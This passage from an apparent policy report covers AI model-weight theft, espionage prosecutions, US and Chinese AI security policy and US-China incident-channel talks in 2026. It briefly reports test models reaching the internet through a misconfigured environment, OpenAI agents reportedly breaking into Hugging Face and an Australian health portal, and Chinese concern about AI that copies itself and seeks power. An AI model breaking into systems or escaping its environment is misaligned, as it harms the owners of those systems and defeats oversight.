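A thief might also find unreleased models. Anthropic's August report described a stronger model, "Model 2", that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A rival that stole one of these could have a better model than any American customer can buy.

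The companies' research results may also be valuable to a thief. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. An adversary that stole those discoveries could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

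### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, and since then no government or company has publicly confirmed a theft by a state. A Reuters article in the autumn of 2026 referred to "few" known cases without naming any. Those cases may have been leaks. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared them with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a customer leaked a model from the French company Mistral. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers published the files, which a spy would keep secret.

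Developers have sometimes been slow to discover or disclose lesser intrusions. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. The New York Times revealed the incident more than a year later.

A few contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and then cut off their access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but the company's own monitoring had missed the unauthorized use of one of its best models, which should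 be easier to notice than a careful theft by a state.

The contractors worked for other companies, as did the people who ran a test environment for Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a mistake in the environment's settings let the models onto the internet and into real computer systems. This was an accident, but it is a further sign that a developer cannot protect a model just by guarding its own offices and network.

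### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved files about chips and software, not model weights. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. At his trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train a large model.

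During that year Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Zhisuan, without telling Google. A Zhisuan document said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google learned about some of his uploads only in December 2023, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Ding told an internal investigator that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

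In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that he meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

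Prosecutors' evidence about the Chinese government included Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme, in which he offered to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". But he applied in late 2023, and the judge wrote that the jury had too little evidence of what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

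On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a Chinese start-up fund called MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to the fund, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It used a law against trade secret theft that does not require proof that the thief intended to help a government. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan and said it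 had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

A jury heard the evidence against Ding, but no court has examined the distillation accusations. That may be one reason the government had not yet imposed sanctions over them.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. Somebody had put it there about two days earlier, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. The complaint alleges that he entered the room on 5 October and checked the spot where the recorder had been, and that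 security staff found a similar device in his bag that day.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. The complaint doesn't explain why he wanted the recordings, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A recorder in a meeting room could not have copied weights, but it could have picked up the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered so hard to protect.

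Senior officials used stronger language than the charge, with Attorney General Todd Blanche saying that stealing "cutting-edge super intelligence technology" was a serious threat to national security. In October prosecutors wrote that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project. They left open whether he wanted "to enrich himself", help a foreign government or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate's offer to pay Alfozan's full bond made the judge doubt that he would lose anything by fleeing.

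These contacts are suspicious, but they would also make sense if he was looking for a job in his home country and his consulate was helping a citizen in trouble. His lawyers pointed out that he had an interview for American citizenship in November. They later said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

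On 24 November the judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He has pleaded not guilty, and the trial should begin in January 2027, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). By early December no American official had publicly blamed the Saudi government, or any other, for the recorder. That is a good reason not to count this case as state espionage, given that public suspicion in the Wen Ho Lee case went well beyond the evidence.

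### The breaches of American agencies

On the day of the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to break into the systems of several American agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. The tool automates parts of an intrusion, so a small team can attack many organisations in quick succession. In some cases, intruders using it gained high-level access to a network in less than three hours, according to an FBI alert from November. The tool is open-source, so both criminals and states can use it.

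It is uncertain who breached the agencies. In its alert, the FBI did not connect Artex to the breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft had separately seen a China-aligned group use the tool against hundreds of organisations, but that does not show the same group attacked the agencies. The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public information, and an official told the Associated Press that the intruders got nothing classified (Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*). China denied any involvement.

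These reports are evidence of what attackers can now do, and so of what a developer has to defend against, though none describes the theft of an AI model. An intruder who can gain control within three hours may do so before a company's security staff work out what an alarm means, although copying several terabytes would take more time.

### What the government has done

When Fox News asked Trump about Chinese espionage, he said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought the Americans were better at it. His administration still prosecuted Ding and punished five Chinese companies, so the remark is a poor guide to its policy on commercial theft, though it may suggest that he would be reluctant to punish China for stealing a model.

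In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their model weights, and for details of their protections. He wrote that a country's security had never before depended so much on the cybersecurity of a few companies, according to Alexandra Alper of Reuters. The companies did not immediately comment.

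Khanna is asking the right questions, because failed attempts to steal the weights would show much about who wants them and how hard they are trying. But a member of the minority cannot force a company to answer. That could change in January, when Democrats take over the House and the new committee chairmen may be willing to issue subpoenas. The companies could reasonably ask to answer in secret, because a list of their protections would also help a thief.

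The administration's main new body is the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After its first meeting, in October, Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities" for AI companies. He cited the OpenAI case as an example of how far people will go, but did not call it state-sponsored (Asianet Newsable). The force set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure protection, and law enforcement. A council of advisers led by David Sacks will study the risks of AI.

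A committee on reporting could fill an important gap by requiring developers to tell the government promptly about suspected thefts. The force has not announced such a rule, or a minimum level of protection for weights. So far the government has mostly acted after a suspected theft, through prosecutions and sanctions. These may deter employees like Ding, who could lose their careers and freedom, but they probably do little to deter a foreign intelligence service whose officers never enter the United States.

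### Voluntary, mandatory or government-run protection

Security is currently up to each developer. The companies know their own systems best and can change their defences faster than a regulator can change a rule. But when a developer slows its research to protect its weights, the whole country benefits while that developer alone falls behind its competitors. Two and a half years after RAND listed steps it thought companies could take within a year, two of the richest are reportedly still at or below the middle of the scale. Anthropic says it has invested heavily in protecting its weights, and attackers have also improved, so the rating does not mean the companies did nothing. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Khanna also does not trust them to write their own rules.

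A legal requirement would put every American developer under the same burden, so none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by being careful. Inspectors could also examine the systems from inside, which RAND reportedly could not do, and report to the government in confidence. Such a rule would be hard to write. RAND did not design its security levels as legal requirements, and a company can meet every item on a list and still have a weakness that nobody thought of. A detailed rule could also be out of date by the time it took effect.

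According to Rosen, proper protection against a state would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can access. The main objection is that each of these measures would slow down researchers, who need to run and alter a model constantly to improve it. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that figure. Suppose strict security slowed American developers by 10 percent. They would make 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12, and their lead over China, which is about seven months, would shrink by 1.2 months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 17 percentage points (1.2/7). A 25 percent slowdown would require a cut of at least 43 points (3/7).

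A real theft would probably do less harm to the lead than this, because the thief would still have to learn how to build the next model. That weakens the case for slowing development to secure weights against China. But the calculation also leaves out terrorists and criminals, who could not train a frontier model themselves and would have few other ways to get one without safeguards. Protecting weights from them requires less security, which should slow development less.

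Government help might make strict security more practical. Rosen wants agencies to give the companies classified assessments of the threats they face, along with specialists who know how state hackers work. This would take little time, although after the June 2026 order against Anthropic a company may hesitate to show officials its weaknesses. The government could also run the protection itself, with its own guards, networks and vetting, but its security record is mixed. Peace activists broke into one of its uranium plants in 2012, and hackers recently breached its agencies, although the CIA's secrets are presumably far better guarded than the system the hackers reached.

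The companies could also lose many of their researchers to government-style vetting, since a large share come from abroad. At a House hearing in June 2026, John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice urged Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" against espionage (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The two criminal cases support his argument. Ding and Alfozan were both lawful permanent residents, whom American export law treats like citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals that used the same definition would not have stopped either of them. Closer monitoring of what employees copy, whatever their nationality, might have caught Ding in 2022.

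A government that wants stricter security could begin with the models that developers do not plan to release. These can stay on a few isolated machines, so strict security would slow down the researchers working on them but not the rest of the business. A model on sale has to run in many data centres to serve its customers, and each copy needs protecting.

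## Official statements and policy: how China and American allies respond

For the Chinese government, the rival with the alarming new model is the United States. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had found software flaws. These flaws would also affect Chinese computers, but Chinese organisations could not use the model to repair them. Chinese officials therefore had to judge the danger mostly from what Anthropic said about its own product.

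### The spy chief's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, the country's foreign intelligence and secret police agency, published an article on AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws in large numbers and link them into attacks automatically. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

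Chen listed six risks and put the threat to Communist Party rule first. He warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply, and he called for more party control over the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement he never made, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

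Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought the article drew a red line before Xi met President Trump in Washington on 24 September. He took it to mean that China would never trade its political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. The timing fits his interpretation, but China's National Cybersecurity Week opened the day after the article appeared, which was reason enough to publish it then. Chen's ministry also stands to gain influence if party leaders worry about foreign AI, much as the US Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles.

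Chen's warning about leaks of sensitive data is easier to link to specific events. The American company Anthropic had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of passing its own users' requests to Claude. The requests allegedly included Chinese military surveillance images and confidential material from Chinese technology companies, according to *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026).

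### Which Chinese measures respond to American models

China has taken many steps on AI since 2024, but most of them either began before Mythos or had another stated purpose.

| Measure | Date | Stated or reported purpose | Link to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI safety framework | September 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | Keeping AI under control, among other aims | None for the first two versions |
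| Alleged secret operation to obtain chips | At least two years old by autumn 2026 | Getting round American export controls | None at the start |
| Advice to AI experts to avoid the United States | Early 2025 | Preventing leaks and arrests | None |
| Guidelines for AI agents | May 2026 | Making developers able to stop faulty agents | Possible from the date, but not the stated purpose |
| New cyber defences at security firms and universities | By June 2026 | Countering attacks that use AI such as Mythos | Direct, but poorly sourced |
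| Warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | July 2026 | Security risks in some versions | Same company, different product |

Chinese regulators addressed uncontrolled AI in their safety framework before Mythos. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* reports that the 2024 version covered AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The framework is only guidance, but binding rules require companies to pass a government security review before they offer an AI service to the public.

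The alleged chip operation was a response to American export controls, which gave China a reason to acquire the technology secretly, as a ban on sales had given the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu*, relaying another New York Times report based on industry sources, says Chen set up a group reporting directly to him that helped Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, including by smuggling. Alex Joske, who studies Chinese intelligence at the consultancy Garnaut Global, inferred that Chen was telling both the party leadership and his own ministry that the AI contest with the United States was a long-term priority.

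China also wants to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build a domestic supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He said they were probably many years behind. The low orders may also reflect distrust, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in an earlier chip, the H20. China had been subsidising its chip industry for more than a decade, so American models were at most an extra reason to continue.

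The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI researchers and executives from visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal details of Chinese work, or that the Americans would arrest them as bargaining chips.

Cyber defence has the most direct link to Mythos. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an unsigned article on a trade news site, describes Chinese security firms and state universities building AI agents and training specialists for cyber defence. Its dramatic language may make ordinary product development sound like a national mobilisation. Chan, more cautiously, thought Chen wanted Beijing to speed up its use of AI to find software flaws and defend against new attackers.

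At the same time, some Chinese companies were deliberately weakening their models' hacking abilities, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). China would be unlikely to encourage this if it were in an all-out race to match Mythos, although companies could weaken only the public versions and give the armed forces stronger ones.

Chen also wrote in his article that the American armed forces' use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had fundamentally changed how wars are fought, and that the side with better targeting algorithms could take the initiative. This is a documented motive for military spending on AI, but it comes from observing a war, and press accounts of the article mention no particular purchase. Chen was still arguing for action five months after Mythos Preview, whereas Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

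### Allies caught in between

American allies can lose access to a model because of Washington's disputes with Beijing or with an American company. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated British and French users the same as Chinese ones.

Nolan reported that within two days of the order, several European politicians had drawn the same conclusion from it. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that British policy put safety ahead of building the country's own AI.

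The politicians were right about the risk, but the order did limited damage. Few hospitals can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A ban on every American model would be far more serious.

These reactions were speeches, and it is hard to tell whether they changed any budget, because European governments were already spending on their own AI. The European Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, and the British government had promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that June. Later spending under either plan would not show that the order had any effect. New money for a backup to American models, or a rule requiring hospitals to have a second supplier, would be better evidence.

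The American chip rule of November 2026 also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A data-centre operator in Thailand, an American treaty ally, may therefore need a licence when an American competitor in Bangkok does not. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried this out, allies that rely on those companies for computing power would lose the most.

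The Netherlands can resist more easily because China and the United States both need the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the most advanced chips. After talks with his Chinese counterpart in Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said that export controls were a Dutch decision and that Congress should not pass a bill to tighten limits on selling chip-making equipment to China. The two ministers also issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. These statements show that Washington can't count on its allies to follow its policy on China, though they were not a response to the June order.

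### The September agreement

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as announcing a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses similar wording but replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". It claims that both leaders agreed to adopt the term, though China continued to write "AI".

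Accounts differ on when the dialogue began. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* places the first talks in November, citing the American administration. The White House text fits the Chinese version better because it refers to the "next" exchange.

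Bessent, who had threatened sanctions on Moonshot in July, led the American side of the September session, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both men also run the trade negotiations, which gives the AI talks access to senior people but also makes it easy for either government to suspend the AI talks over tariffs or chips.

The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. Bessent mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and the danger that terrorists or other groups could get help with cyber or biological weapons. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a shared scale for grading risks. It also wanted rules on which incidents a government must report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted more countries to take part, and the Chinese foreign ministry said the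 United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Both sides were worried about uncontrolled agents, so that is probably the easiest subject to agree on.

### Whether a stolen model would count as an incident

The published texts do not define an "incident", and they do not settle whether a stolen model would count, a question raised by Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date for the channel and had not explained what information each side would share. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds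 Remain Unclear* (2026).

The specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described other events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. In 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal in Australia. Chan suggested seriously harmful accidents, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks that use AI. Her category would cover an attack using a stolen model, but not necessarily the theft itself.

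A warning channel works best when the government that knows about an incident wants the other to know too. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's network by accident, Washington would want to say so before Beijing concluded it was under attack. A thief has no such reason to report a theft, and the victim may also want to keep quiet to protect its sources.

The channel could still help after a theft. A government that found a foreign intruder near its best model could ask for an explanation before retaliating, which might prevent a mistake if the intruder was a criminal. But it would have no way to check the answer, and since China routinely denies hacking, another denial would be weak evidence either way.

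Australia is not part of the agreement, although it reported one of the incidents that made such a channel seem necessary. An ally outside the agreement would have to rely on Washington or the company for a warning.

### The November talks

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical discussions but had nothing to announce (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Both descriptions may have been accurate, but Rubio's suggests little had been settled.

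Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. Bessent said on television that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI must remain under human control, without mentioning military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed on a narrower rule, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

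The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, as planned. Officials were due to hold a separate round of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November, and a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as due that month. Both reports predate the meeting, so neither shows that it took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

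### How far official statements reveal intentions

A claim is more believable when both governments make it, because each would probably object if the other misreported an agreement. Both have reported the incident channel and the general principle of human control, but China has not mentioned the military agreement that Bessent described. Its silence could mean that Xi made no such promise, or that he made it and did not want to limit his armed forces in writing.

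Some statements are mainly for an audience at home. In November Trump told CBS News that "China has no guardrails" while explaining why he did not want to slow American developers down. The claim is false, since China reviews AI services before their release, so it is better evidence of his domestic argument than of his view of China. Chen's demand for more party control likewise suits a minister whose job is to protect the party.

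Official statements about foreign hacking and espionage can omit important facts about a government's own conduct. Chen described foreign hacking at length without discussing China's own. Martin notes that leaked technical documents appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. American officials also usually complain about Chinese espionage without mentioning their own, although Trump has admitted that the United States spies on China.

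Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of what it wants. The United States announced its new chip rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the meeting, and Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in person. Trump had reportedly postponed tougher limits, and said that day, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Each government evidently wanted the meeting enough to tolerate some friction over chips.

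The incident channel will provide a similar test. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Such a requirement would be unpopular with companies and could expose embarrassing failures, so a government that imposed one would probably be serious about using the channel.
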